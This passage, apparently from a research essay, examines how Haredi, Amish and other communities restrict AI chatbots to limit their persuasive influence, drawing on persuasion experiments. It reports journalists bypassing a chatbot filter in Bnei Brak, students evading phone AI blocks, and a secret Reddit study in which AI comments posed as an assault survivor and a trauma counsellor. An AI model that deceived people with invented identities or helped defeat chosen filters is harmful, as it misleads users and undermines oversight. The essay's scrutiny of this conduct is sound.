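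American communities have no such committee. They depend on filtering companies and on organisations such as the Technology Awareness Group, or TAG, whose staff alter people's devices to meet religious standards. TAG makes a basic phone kosher by removing the browser and any hidden way of opening a link, according to Let's Talk Tech (2026), a bulletin for Haredi teachers. Schools do much of the enforcement. In 2015 a local newspaper reported that Skver schools required parents to accept a set of rules, including a ban on cell phones without web filters, or risk having their children expelled. Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023) cites that report in its account of the first important Haredi ruling on AI.

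### From the internet to AI

That ruling followed a pattern that Haredi leaders had set with the internet. In May 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, the New York Mets' stadium, to hear rabbis condemn the internet. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, that the organisers originally wanted a total ban but soon saw that it was impossible. They settled for filtering, and a small industry developed to supply filters and browserless phones. Fourteen years later, Haredi communities in America depend economically on the internet. Online selling suits them because it lets men stay anonymous and women work from home.

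In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the 16 members of the rabbinical court in New Square, the Skver group's village north of New York City, declared AI "prohibited in all cases, in every way and form, even via phone". They compared it to an unfiltered internet connection, open to unlimited heresy. Other Hasidic leaders in the region issued similar warnings that spring, including the rebbes of Bobov and of both branches of Satmar. Gold reported in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* that two filtering companies, Meshimer and Geder, told customers they would block AI-powered websites until they found an effective way to filter them. The companies were already preparing for the kind of compromise that followed Citi Field.

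On 4 January 2026, Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, called an emergency meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey. Leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas attended. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* reports that they decided to hold a day of prayer and fasting, on which schools and yeshivas would speak about the dangers of AI and set firm rules against it, especially against services people reach by calling or texting. The rabbis also wanted to promote phones and phone lines that block AI. The fast still had no date at a second meeting that week.

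Gur, a Hasidic group whose communities are mostly in Israel, went further in February. A decree signed by its rabbis in Israel, London and the United States forbade any dialogue with an AI, even for work or through a company's automated customer service, though it allowed for some supervised tools that only produce output. Israel National News quotes the rabbis as calling AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and more dangerous than a completely open internet.

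Satmar issued the bleakest ruling at the end of May. Aaron Teitelbaum, whom Tikvah's *In Lebanon, Did the U.S. Blink First, or Iran?* (2026) identifies as the leader of one of its two branches, gave an emergency address that the group broadcast live to all its institutions. He recalled that the solution to computers, videos and smartphones had been to keep them out of the house. "This time there is no such solution," he said, because people could reach AI even from a kosher phone. According to Israel National News, he told followers to report anyone they knew was using AI to the administration of that person's institution at once, or bear the sin. A community that can no longer block the device has to go back to watching the user, as the Amish do, although Satmar members report to an administration instead of raising the matter at a meeting of equals.

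Some equally severe speakers now take a degree of internet use for granted. At a rally in Tiberias in August 2026, Rabbi Pinchas Erlanger said that a permit to use filtered internet for work does not allow a person to read the news, shop or look for entertainment (Arutz Sheva, *רב ליטאי*, 2026). This would severely limit most people's use, but it assumes that people have permits. David, a 32-year-old from a conservative Lithuanian community in Israel, described a meeting at which a leading rabbi told his own side that banning the internet was no longer possible. The remaining question was how much access to allow.

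### Why the rabbis object

Fear of forbidden content explains much of the 2023 ban, and it was also the earlier argument against the internet. By 2026 the rabbis were also objecting to AI itself, and several of their objections would apply even to a chatbot that never mentioned sex or heresy.

One objection to AI concerns religious study. Haredi life is built around *ameilut*, or toil, the effort of working through religious texts, which the medieval commentator Rashi treated as the essence of a life based on the Torah. A Haredi leader told Keene that getting a short religious talk for his Sabbath table "at the push of a button" would be a problem. He wanted people to open the book, find a question and work out an answer, because the process is part of what makes study holy. At the second Lakewood meeting, Rabbi Malkiel Kotler, one of the heads of the town's largest yeshiva, said that Torah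 learned through AI does not merit the blessing that Jews say before study. A reader of The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* asked what this meant for someone who gets a reference from an AI and then looks up the passage himself. The question is fair, since a library catalogue also helps readers find sources.

The objection that chatbots take the toil out of study has little to do with persuasion, and making chatbots more accurate or neutral would not resolve it. Keeping that toil would still indirectly support a community's independence, because people who are used to producing their own questions and answers can compare a chatbot's answers with their own.

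The worry about people confiding in chatbots is closer to persuasion. The Gur rabbis wrote that many people had found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to talking to it. One of the rabbis at Lakewood feared that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear will be unable to cope with friction in real life, especially in marriage. Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, who rules on religious law and appears in Haredi media, said a man told him that he and his wife had not spoken for four months. Chuta asked how that was possible, since one side usually gives in after a day or two. The man said his wife was having heart-to-heart conversations with an AI and no longer needed him. The story is second-hand and the marriage may have had other troubles, but it describes someone talking to the same chatbot day after day about the things that matter most to her, which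 the laboratory studies don't cover.

*The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, quotes Chuta, whose main concern was authority. A Haredi man with a legal question takes it to his rabbi, who gives him one answer. Chuta said that a chatbot presents all the opinions and the user picks the easiest. Even if it never made a mistake, it would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything". He added that if something else controlled people, it would pull them in different directions.

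Critics have long said that the rules are really meant to protect rabbis' authority. During the 2022 dispute over phones, the sociologist Shlomo Fischer said the Haredi outcry had nothing to do with content and that the rabbis were afraid of losing their authority. Chuta largely agrees, but he thinks the authority is worth having. He clearly defends the community's independence but argues against the individual's, since he says he would never tell a questioner about the opposing opinions and let him choose. Someone who thinks members should be able to weigh evidence for themselves will see the chatbot's list of opinions as an improvement, at least if the list is accurate and the user doesn't simply choose the easiest opinion.

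### Ways round the block

The Lakewood meeting was urgent because a phone without a browser can still reach AI. The Skver rabbis had already warned in a 2023 letter that people could use the new services by text message and even on "simple phones", as VINnews reported at the time. By 2026, companies had published numbers that anyone could call or text to reach an AI, as the young concrete worker in Ohio did with his flip phone. In Israel, the rabbis' committee can block a number on every kosher phone at once, but the United States has no equivalent, as Israel National News noted in explaining the Lakewood rabbis' alarm. American phone makers and schools each have to do their own blocking.

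Phone makers added AI blocks quickly once they started. In early January 2026, Let's Talk Tech could recommend only one phone with an AI block, and warned that another brand was unprotected. It also reported that some students were delaying a software update on a third phone, for instance by leaving it in battery-saver mode, to keep a loophole open. By 20 February, according to Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), the makers of several more phones had added blocks. The bulletin, whose sponsor sells such phones, advised yeshivas to block a short core list of numbers on their own lines. No list can be complete, because anybody can set up a new number that forwards calls to a chatbot, but the bulletin expected the core list to deal with most of the problem. That may be right, since many people won't look for an unlisted number, though in a dormitory one student who finds it can share it with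 the others.

According to the same bulletin, an office worker with a computer uses AI for particular tasks and gets weather and news from other sites, while someone whose only connection is a chatbot on the telephone asks it about everything, and it becomes "their window to the world". If this is right, it is a problem for any policy of blocking, because the people whom the old rules protect best are the most exposed once a chatbot gets through, with nothing to check its answers against. The bulletin gives no data for this, but a teenager who asks one chatbot all his questions gives it far more chances to persuade him than users in the American field experiment gave theirs.

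A web filter on a computer can block an address or check a page before showing it, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its answers can't be approved in advance. Filtering companies have therefore tried to control the chatbot itself. One says it inserts filtering instructions into the AI engine, which are meant to make the model avoid forbidden subjects.

Shomrim tested this in a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The centre serves people with no computer at home, and its machines had a strict filter that once allowed only email and government websites. ChatGPT at first avoided forbidden subjects, but Spiriton reports that it took only a few minutes to get past the restrictions. The model then discussed sexual orientation, the harm that conversion therapy can do, and theologies that deny a supreme being. It offered ways to contact support groups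 and encouraged a user who presented himself as a yeshiva student to think more independently of his community. It also encouraged him to enlist for military service, from which many Haredi men have been exempt, and told him whom to contact.

The journalists tested one filter in one place, and they were trying to get past it. Someone who only wanted help with a spreadsheet might never have noticed that the filter was weak. But the filter is meant for people troubled by one of these questions, and they would have had the same motive to persist as the journalists.

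In the exchanges that Spiriton published, the AI mostly supported doubts the user had already expressed. When it argued for enlistment, it cited the rule in Jewish law that everyone must go out to fight in a commanded war. As far as the report shows, nobody had instructed it to persuade anyone. As in the British petition experiments, the main effect may be on people who already lean that way. Here, the AI encouraged users' private doubts and gave them a telephone number. Whether that counts as outside interference or as help depends on whether one is concerned with the community's independence or the individual's. A young woman who left a Hasidic community told Spiriton that she could not imagine having done so without AI.

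Stricter filtering can also drive people away from filters. According to David, the companies' attempts to control AI made it work badly for people who needed it in their jobs, and several of his friends removed their strict filters for that reason. They would then have lost the filter's protection against everything else. This is only one account, but the incentive he describes is real, because as AI improves, people lose more by keeping a filter that makes it work badly. Even Chuta, who vehemently opposes AI, has one daughter in graphic design and another in accounting who use it regularly.

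Approved phones also fail in more ordinary ways. In September 2026, students at the Chevron yeshiva in Jerusalem discovered that the phones their yeshiva had approved would run almost any app from a second user account. One student said they had been trying to download religious lectures, and that notices in the yeshiva had told them to create the account. Each student had provided a security cheque for 1,500 shekels as a guarantee against deliberately breaching the phone. The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* (2026) also reports that the yeshiva introduced the phones to combat the widespread use of smartphones that look like kosher phones.

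### Whether a broken rule still works

In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria, a scholar at Seton Hall University in New Jersey, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States said they used AI at least once a week, and two-thirds asked it questions about religious law. If use is this common, efforts to restrict AI may seem pointless. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Times of Israel* article, gives these figures without the number of respondents or how Tsuria found them.

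The 94% is not a reliable estimate for all Haredim, because a survey that people answer online, or hear about from friends who work with computers, will miss those who keep the rules most strictly. They are also the least likely to answer a university researcher's questions. In telephone interviews with 795 Haredim, reported in the Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022), only about 80% said they used the internet at all. America may differ from Israel, and people can now reach AI without the internet, but weekly use by 94% of the whole Haredi population would still be surprising.

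The two-thirds figure, even as a rough indication, is more worrying for the rabbis, because these people would otherwise have taken at least some of those questions to a rabbi. Religious law governs what a Haredi family eats, how it spends the Sabbath and when husband and wife may touch. If a large minority of Haredim regularly asked AI such questions, they would be getting rulings from a few companies' models, which they had never agreed to follow. Haredi authorities have not stopped the practice, and TAG's founder, Nechemia Gottlieb, admits that effective control is not yet possible. One of his staff in the Hasidic part of Brooklyn had been making devices kosher for ten years before a customer asked him to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp.

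The history of the internet in Haredi communities suggests that a rule can fail as a ban and still have a large effect. The Algemeiner's *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008* (2021) reports a survey taken after years of rabbinic opposition. Use had risen steeply, but only 46% of Haredim used WhatsApp, compared with 97% of other Israeli Jews, and 61% had a computer at home, compared with 88%. Some of the gap would exist without any rule, because Haredi families tend to be large and have less money, and their schools teach little English or mathematics. But poverty would presumably limit computer ownership at least as much as the use of a free messaging service. The gap is much wider for WhatsApp, which people mostly use on the smartphones that rabbis oppose, than for home computers, which rabbis allow with a filter.

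People may also have concealed their use from the interviewers. Yitzchak Amit, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, said at a hearing in August 2026 that many Haredim carry a kosher phone "for show" and a smartphone for real use. The Haredi party Shas called this arrogant, and the commentator Suri Roth said he was generalising from a joke. In The Yeshiva World's *Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* (2026), a reader suggested asking the phone companies how many phones of each kind are in use in each town, which would be much better evidence than either side has offered. Interviews with Haredim in 2022 confirm that some people have two phones, including an estate agent who said he revered his rabbis but could not work without a smartphone, but the interviews don't show how common this is.

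Many of those who keep the rules seem to do so willingly. Over 80% of the people the Israel Internet Association interviewed worried about becoming addicted to the internet or wasting time on it, and 76% worried about their children's values. Only 34% worried that using it might harm marriage prospects or school admission. The great majority of those with a filter did not want access to anything it blocked. Because they want the restriction, a filter can work for them even if it is easy to bypass. However, these interviews took place before chatbots became useful at work, and David's friends may have given the same answer then.

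AI will probably be harder to slow down than the smartphone was. A family can refuse to buy a second phone, and a school can ask for the number. But people can reach AI through the office computer and the telephone line, which rabbis have already approved, and calling a chatbot does not change the caller's kosher number. Little more than three years after ChatGPT's release, David said that almost everyone in his community had internet access and that everyone consulted ChatGPT. "Everyone" is surely an overstatement, but the internet took much longer to become that common.

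Louis Keene, who reported on the Lakewood meeting, told Byron that however strict a rabbi's rule is, it doesn't matter if nobody observes it. A rule that people break in secret doesn't limit their exposure to the chatbot, but it still affects what they can say in public. A man who hides his smartphone because his neighbours would disapprove can hardly cite ChatGPT as an authority in the study hall. That may slow the spread of whatever the chatbot has told him. But if he has asked about enlistment and found the answer convincing, he also cannot easily repeat it to his rabbi or study partner, so he never hears what they would have said against it.

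## Slower and narrower versions of a tool

People have less reason to hide a tool if their community offers a version they can use openly. Amish and Mennonite craftsmen have built such versions of the telephone and the computer, and some Hasidic groups allow AI under conditions that change how people use it. Nobody has tested these arrangements against a persuasive AI, and the Amish devices are older than chatbots. But one of the 2026 persuasion experiments slowed an AI down and shortened its messages, which gives a rough idea of what such limits could achieve.

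### Amish devices

Some Amish work crews share a black-box phone, an ordinary landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network. It runs on power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Ems first heard about it from a business owner in a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. The crews needed a way to call from the road, but several ministers wanted members to give up the cell phones they already had. The ministers feared that private text messages would make affairs easier and that smartphones would tempt people with pornography. The black-box phone carries only speech, and the rest of the crew can hear the call. Amish America's *The Amish "Black Box" Phone* adds that the phone is so bulky that everyone nearby can see who is using it and for how long.

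In *Critical Making*, Ems compares this kind of inconvenience to a speed bump. The paper draws on interviews with 34 Amish business and church leaders and on advertisements in a trade journal for Amish and similar communities. Ems saw in the advertised devices a preference for shared ownership and for conversations that others can overhear, so that people can hold one another to account.

The Classic Word Processor addresses a different risk, which is outside material reaching the user. Its maker, Allen Hoover, belongs to the Old Order Mennonites, a group closely related to the Amish. He began selling it in the mid-2000s, after other companies had stopped making word processors. It has programs for writing, spreadsheets, accounts and technical drawing, but no modem, sound, photographs or games, and the owner can't add anything. Hoover even removed an address book because it connected to an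 email program. Since owners couldn't install software for their own printers, he included 600 printer drivers. In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), he explains that 50 home computers will end up as 50 different systems, and he wanted every unit to be identical. This also makes the machines easier for a church to evaluate, because members who have examined one know what is on all of them.

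PcFreeMail lets a business without the internet exchange emails by fax. A customer writes to a normal email address, and the service turns the message into a fax. To reply, the business owner writes the customer's email address at the top of a page and faxes it to the service, which sends it as an email. The owner has no browser and so can't drift to other websites, and a third party handles every message. Some Amish businesses pay people to do something similar. When an engine repair shop's suppliers stopped accepting faxed orders, the shop began faxing its orders to a local printing company, whose staff place them online.

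It's hard to keep a tool narrow. Hoover estimates that he sells 400 machines a year. Some communities banned them as too close to computers, which he says he understands. More often, a community adopted his machine, grew dissatisfied that he wouldn't allow more programs, made its own and eventually began using the internet. By 2014 a rival brand was advertising word processors that ran Windows and could join a local network. One advertisement for a black-box phone now offers fax and email printing. Each addition is small and has a business reason, much like the changes that enter the Ordnung by default. Hoover never asked his church for permission to start, so his machine has stayed narrow for two decades mostly because he refuses to change it.

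A go-between may also have an interest in wider use of the technology. The owner of the printing company told Ems that putting Amish catalogues online behind a login was a necessary baby step towards full adoption of the internet. When a competitor began offering websites to his Amish customers, the owner called all of them to say he made websites too.

### Hasidic rules on dialogue

Gur's ban on dialogue with AI restricts how a person uses a device rather than the device itself. It exempts tools that only produce output, such as image generators. According to Israel National News, these tools must not allow open-ended interaction, and a Gur centre supervises and approves their use. The rabbis banned dialogue because they worried that people were making friends with a chatbot, which could happen whatever they talked about. Because the ban applies to flip phones as much as to computers, it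 also avoids the difficulty that Lewis Wengerd's call to ChatGPT exposed in Ohio.

Based on figures from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 comparison of conversations with single messages, a single message had about 71% of a conversation's persuasive effect for GPT-4o (1 divided by 1.41) and about 66% for GPT-4.5. Gur's own example, making images, is far from political argument, and the community's supervisors can refuse to approve a tool that writes. But a group that banned dialogue and let members request a finished essay would still be exposed to roughly two-thirds of the effect, if these results carry over.

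The media committee of Karlin-Stolin, another Hasidic group, allows adults to converse with AI but forbids teenagers to use it by text or voice, even with a parent present. If a teenager needs something from it, the parents are to consult the AI themselves and pass on only answers they have vetted. Young women who have finished seminary and are studying for a profession may use it for their studies under their parents' oversight. Adults may ask for specific, necessary information, but they must keep the session short and should check the results for accuracy and for conflict with religious values. Israel National News reports that the committee also tells them not to ask about religious law, warning that AI may invent sources.

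Under this rule, a parent talks to the AI in the teenager's place. Parents are unlikely to be much better at spotting false claims than the participants in the 2026 experiments. If a parent accepts a bad argument, the child hears it from someone they trust. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Still, a parent who reads several hundred words will probably repeat only a few sentences, and having to explain an answer to a 15-year-old is a good reason to check it.

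A go-between can also keep the user's age, opinions and worries from the AI, but this would probably give little protection, because personalisation had a weak effect in the 2025 experiments.

### What happened when researchers slowed an AI down

In the June 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. The elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 1,396 conversations with a restricted version. They delayed each reply by a waiting time drawn for it, with an average of 92 seconds. Length was harder to control because the models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day based on the length of its earlier messages. Replies averaged 55 words, close to the goal of 51.

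The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points. The unrestricted AI moved it by about 13.8 points, 4.1 more than the debaters, and the restricted AI moved it by about 9.7, the same as the debaters. The limits therefore removed about 30% of the AI's persuasive effect (4.1 out of 13.8). The study's direct estimate of the gap between the two versions of the AI was 4.2 points, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.5, so the true reduction could plausibly be between 20% and 40%.

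Slowing a chatbot to the pace of a human typist would be a modest gain for a community. The chatbot would still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and it would be available to every member at any hour.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one, so cutting the claims by two-thirds removed less than a third of the effect. Across all the human and AI conditions, persuasion rose steeply with the first few claims and more slowly after that. The difference between the two AI versions works out to about 2.5 points for each halving of the number of claims. If that continued, an AI that made only three claims would still move opinion by between four and five points, about as much as an untrained member of the public did. This extrapolates from two conditions, but it suggests that a community would have to impose very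 tight limits to make a chatbot unpersuasive.

Such limits would also make a chatbot less useful. On 100-point scales, participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned from it. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the AI understood them fell by roughly half as much. The same facts seem to make a chatbot both persuasive and informative, so a length limit cannot reduce one without reducing the other. A length limit would do the least harm where people need only a short answer, such as the weight of an excavator.

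The experiment can't show whether the shorter messages or the longer waits made the difference, because the researchers changed both at once. Other evidence points to the shorter messages. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for writing tasks or advice. Its replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then appeared at the same speed for everyone. People who waited only 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though the longest waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt its reliability. The study did not measure persuasion, but its results raise the possibility that slowness alone would make a chatbot more convincing.

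The only more direct tests of length have used AI models as the audience. In *Reasoning or Rambling* (2025), AI models tried to change other models' answers, and those that could write longer arguments generally succeeded more often. People may not react the same way, though the result fits the findings on claims.

A delay might still help by giving people time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI persuades people because its long, rapid messages leave them little time to argue back. But opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-designed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A pause may therefore help more when someone has a reason to use it for checking, as a Karlin-Stolin parent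 does, than when they are just waiting for the next message.

Friction could also reduce persuasion by making people use the chatbot less. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked to voice agents that took between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds to answer. Slower agents were less engaging, and participants were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 31 liked the fastest agent best and 33 disliked the slowest. Because a single conversation has little effect months later, how often members talk to a chatbot may matter more to a community than how persuasive each conversation is. A slow chatbot that people consult once a month could therefore be a much better trade-off than you would expect from the 30% figure. But this works only if people don't have a faster chatbot. If they do, they may switch to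 it, like David's friends who removed their filters when AI stopped working properly.

### Which limits reach the persuasion

Much of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns the number of claims an AI makes and the back-and-forth of conversation. Privacy also matters, because other members of a community cannot answer an argument they never hear. The Amish and Hasidic designs differ in how much they affect the number of claims, the back-and-forth, and privacy.

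| Design | Number of claims | Back-and-forth | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box phone | Only as many as a voice can speak | Unlimited | The crew can overhear |
| Classic Word Processor | None from outside | None | Depends on where it stands |
| PcFreeMail | As many as fit in a fax | Slow | The service handles every message |
| Gur's rule | Whatever one output contains | Forbidden | Supervisors approve the use |
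| Karlin-Stolin's rule for teenagers | Only what a parent passes on | None with the AI | A parent knows every question |

The telephone limits a chatbot's speed by accident. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a caller needs two minutes to hear what the unrestricted AI wrote in one reply. Speech is still about four times as fast as the restricted AI, which averaged 36 words a minute including waiting time. The experiments used only text, so the comparison does not show how persuasive a spoken chatbot would be. Listeners might trust a voice more than text, or they might lose track of the claims.

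The black-box phone's main advantage is that other people would hear a member's call to a chatbot. A carpenter who wanted to ask it whether his church was too strict would have to ask in front of his workmates, so he probably wouldn't. If he did, they could disagree with the answer on the drive home. None of the persuasion experiments tested whether having company makes a person harder to persuade, but having others listen would give the church a chance to notice gradual changes in belief that go unseen when each member has a private chatbot.

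If someone used PcFreeMail to email a chatbot, the reply could be any length, so a single fax might contain dozens of claims. But it would arrive on paper in an office, and the owner would have to write every follow-up question by hand. That would slow the conversation and leave a copy that others could read.

A topic filter can keep a chatbot off heresy and sex but still let it talk for an hour, privately and at full speed, about marriage, money or whether to join the army. The filter that Spiriton described in Bnei Brak failed even to block the subjects on its list. Even a perfect topic filter would protect only the beliefs that its designers had thought of in advance. That could help a community with a few central doctrines a lot. It would help less against slow changes in taste or priorities, which seldom come up as a single forbidden question.

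### Chatbots that communities build

A community can also adopt a chatbot of its own. In April 2023, days after the Skver rabbis banned AI, Moishy Goldstein released one called Kosher.Chat. He was a music producer and educator from Chabad, a Hasidic movement that has been much more open to new technology. He told The Jerusalem Post that a friend had suggested making a chatbot that would meet the rabbis' concerns. Pardes' *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025) describes Kosher.Chat as essentially a filtered ChatGPT. It officially answered only questions unrelated to the Torah, and would not handle questions about prayer times.

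Rav Dicta is a chatbot that answers religious questions from rabbinic literature. NEWSru.co.il reports that in 2025 representatives of Chabad proposed such a chatbot to Moshe Koppel, a professor who heads the Israeli nonprofit Dicta. Koppel wants to gather every important Jewish book in one database that people can search and study. He says Rav Dicta is mainly for learning and should not replace a living rabbi.

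Some users may treat Koppel's model as a rabbi anyway. Avraham, in *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, describes it as including an automatic *posek*, someone who rules on religious law, and calls the results quite impressive. He discusses another rabbi's worry that such a program would rule from the sources alone, without feeling for the person asking. Avraham only partly agrees. He believes a rabbi needs to understand the person's situation, but should then set out the options and the drawbacks of each and let the person choose. Binyamin Chuta objected to chatbots precisely because they present all the opinions, so a list of answers that he might see as a loss of authority could be roughly what Avraham thinks a rabbi should provide.

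Restricting a chatbot to rabbinic books limits its sources, but it can still make a great many claims in a private conversation. Religious sources also disagree with one another, so its designer has to decide which opinions it puts first. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, avoids that responsibility. Its chief product officer, Michael Kellman, had seen a bot that used the writings of Maimonides, a twelfth-century philosopher and physician, to answer questions about stem cells. In eJewishPhilanthropy's *Textual Analysis*, he says of such projects, "We're running in the other direction." Sefaria wants AI to help people read the texts themselves. This leaves readers more of the work of interpretation, which the Haredi defenders of toil also want to protect.

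An outside company may still largely control a chatbot that carries a community's name. Kosher.Chat ran on a model from OpenAI, the company whose technology the Skver rabbis had just condemned. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it, for example by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A community that adds a filter to such a model can choose what to block, but the supplier still controls the training.

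A community could avoid this by running a freely available model on its own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that many small models can run on a laptop, so a machine as isolated as Hoover's could in principle contain a chatbot. Nobody outside could replace the model, so if a church approved it after a trial, members would keep using the same model the church had observed. It would be a weaker tool, its information would become outdated, and somebody would still have to check what its developer had trained it to do.

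Whoever instructed that model would then have a persuader of their own. The 2025 experiments showed that even a small model can be trained to persuade, and leaders with some technical help could do this themselves. Suppose a member took doubts about a doctrine to the community's chatbot, and the leaders had told it to argue for the doctrine as persuasively as it could. The group's beliefs would be safe from outsiders, but the member would face a more skilful advocate than a human preacher, with nobody there to take the other side. Members would be better protected if they could read the chatbot's instructions and vote on them, because they would at least know what it had been told to make them believe.

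## Collective rules on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in schools

A religious community of twenty households can meet after a service and vote on how a tool should work. Secular groups usually have less in common. Wikipedia editors and Reddit users may never meet, and anyone who dislikes a rule can leave without losing family or friends. Some of these groups have still made rules about AI, as have two large school systems, and their experience gives some idea of how much collective control depends on religion.

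### Why people may need to refuse together

One reason for a group to decide whether to use a technology, instead of leaving the choice to each person, is that refusing alone can leave a person worse off than refusing together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this difference among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

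The researchers first asked how much money each student would want for giving up an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. TikTok users wanted $55 on average. The researchers then described a larger study, in which they would also pay the other participating students at the same university to give up their accounts, and the average fell to $39. Finally, each student chose between keeping TikTok and switching it off for all participating students, including themselves. Even without being paid, 60% of users preferred the shutdown, and on average users would have paid $24 for it. The results for Instagram were similar but weaker. Users wanted $47 to leave on their own and would have paid $6 for everyone to leave.

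Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would be better off if nobody did. If the average user is $24 worse off than in a world without TikTok, and quitting alone would make that user another $55 worse off, then being the only person without it costs about $79 over four weeks. Similarly, students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to switch it off for the others.

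The shutdown never took place because it required two-thirds of the students at a university, and no university reached that share. Students in the Instagram study had estimated a 45% chance on average that it would happen, so most of them probably took the question fairly seriously. Only 57% of the TikTok users who started the survey agreed to continue, so the averages may not hold for students in general.

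The $39 figure suggests that agreement alone may not solve the problem. Even with the others leaving, 72% of TikTok users still wanted to be paid to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that coordination might not end the trap, since people may want to keep the app for themselves after everyone else has given it up. A group that agrees to refuse something therefore needs a way to notice members who keep using it, and some response when it finds them.

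AI creates the same kind of trap when people are worse off without it because others use it. A student whose teacher grades on a curve may use a chatbot only because her classmates do, and an Amish builder may use one because rival firms can prepare bids faster with it. Both might be relieved if everyone had to stop. But many uses of a chatbot are more like using a map. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google Maps and similar apps, users on average valued them highly even when the choice applied to everyone. A man who asks a chatbot to explain his blood test benefits just as much if his neighbours do the same, so a ban would take away that benefit without relieving any pressure on him.

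The trap describes persuasion less well. The students knew they disliked what TikTok was doing to their campus and could put a price on it, but people whose opinions a chatbot has shifted may not know it, and so would have no reason to pay for a ban. The argument for deciding together about persuasion is that each member's beliefs affect the rest of the group, because someone who has changed her mind goes on to vote, teach and argue with the others.

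### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone whose view changes can award a "delta" to the commenter who changed it. Volunteer moderators can remove comments and ban accounts, and the forum's rules allowed AI-written comments only if the poster disclosed them. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, calls the rules "extremely well developed".

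From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit from dozens of accounts to see whether the comments could change people's minds. They posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers read the comments before posting them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

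PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI's posts were three to six times as persuasive as those of humans. This is a much larger lead than AI had over people in the British experiments, but the two can't be compared directly. Many human comments on a forum are a line or two written quickly, while the debaters in Britain had prepared for hours and were competing for money. People also come to r/changemyview because they are willing to change their minds. And the AI could support its arguments with invented personal experiences, such as surviving an assault, which an honest chatbot couldn't do and which readers couldn't check as they could a statistic.

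Still, this was an experiment on a working community whose members chose what to discuss and didn't know they were taking part. Members were also asking for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to wait for its subject to come up, as the chatbot in the eight-week American experiment did.

The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, in a notice that was "part of a disclosure step" in the study, as Ho (2025) reports. In late April 2025 the moderators announced to members that the experiment had taken place. The university at first stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not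 be published and that it was investigating how the team had done the research (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

These sanctions worked only because the researchers could be identified, had an employer, and were following a study plan that required them to disclose what they had done. A political campaign or a foreign intelligence service would not have notified the moderators. The moderators could have banned any account they identified, but new accounts are easy to create. A group can therefore enforce a rule against AI participants only to the extent that it can detect them, and this large forum, whose members enjoy finding fault with arguments, had not exposed the project in four months.

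Better detection would create its own problems. Reddit could require proof that each account belongs to a real person, but someone who wants to discuss an assault may be willing to do so only under a false name. Proof of identity also wouldn't stop a real person from pasting in a chatbot's reply. If moderators instead judged posts by their style, they would sometimes accuse a human, perhaps someone telling a true and painful story. The Amish rarely face this difficulty because they know their neighbours, whereas members of r/changemyview know one another mostly through text, which is what language models are best at producing.

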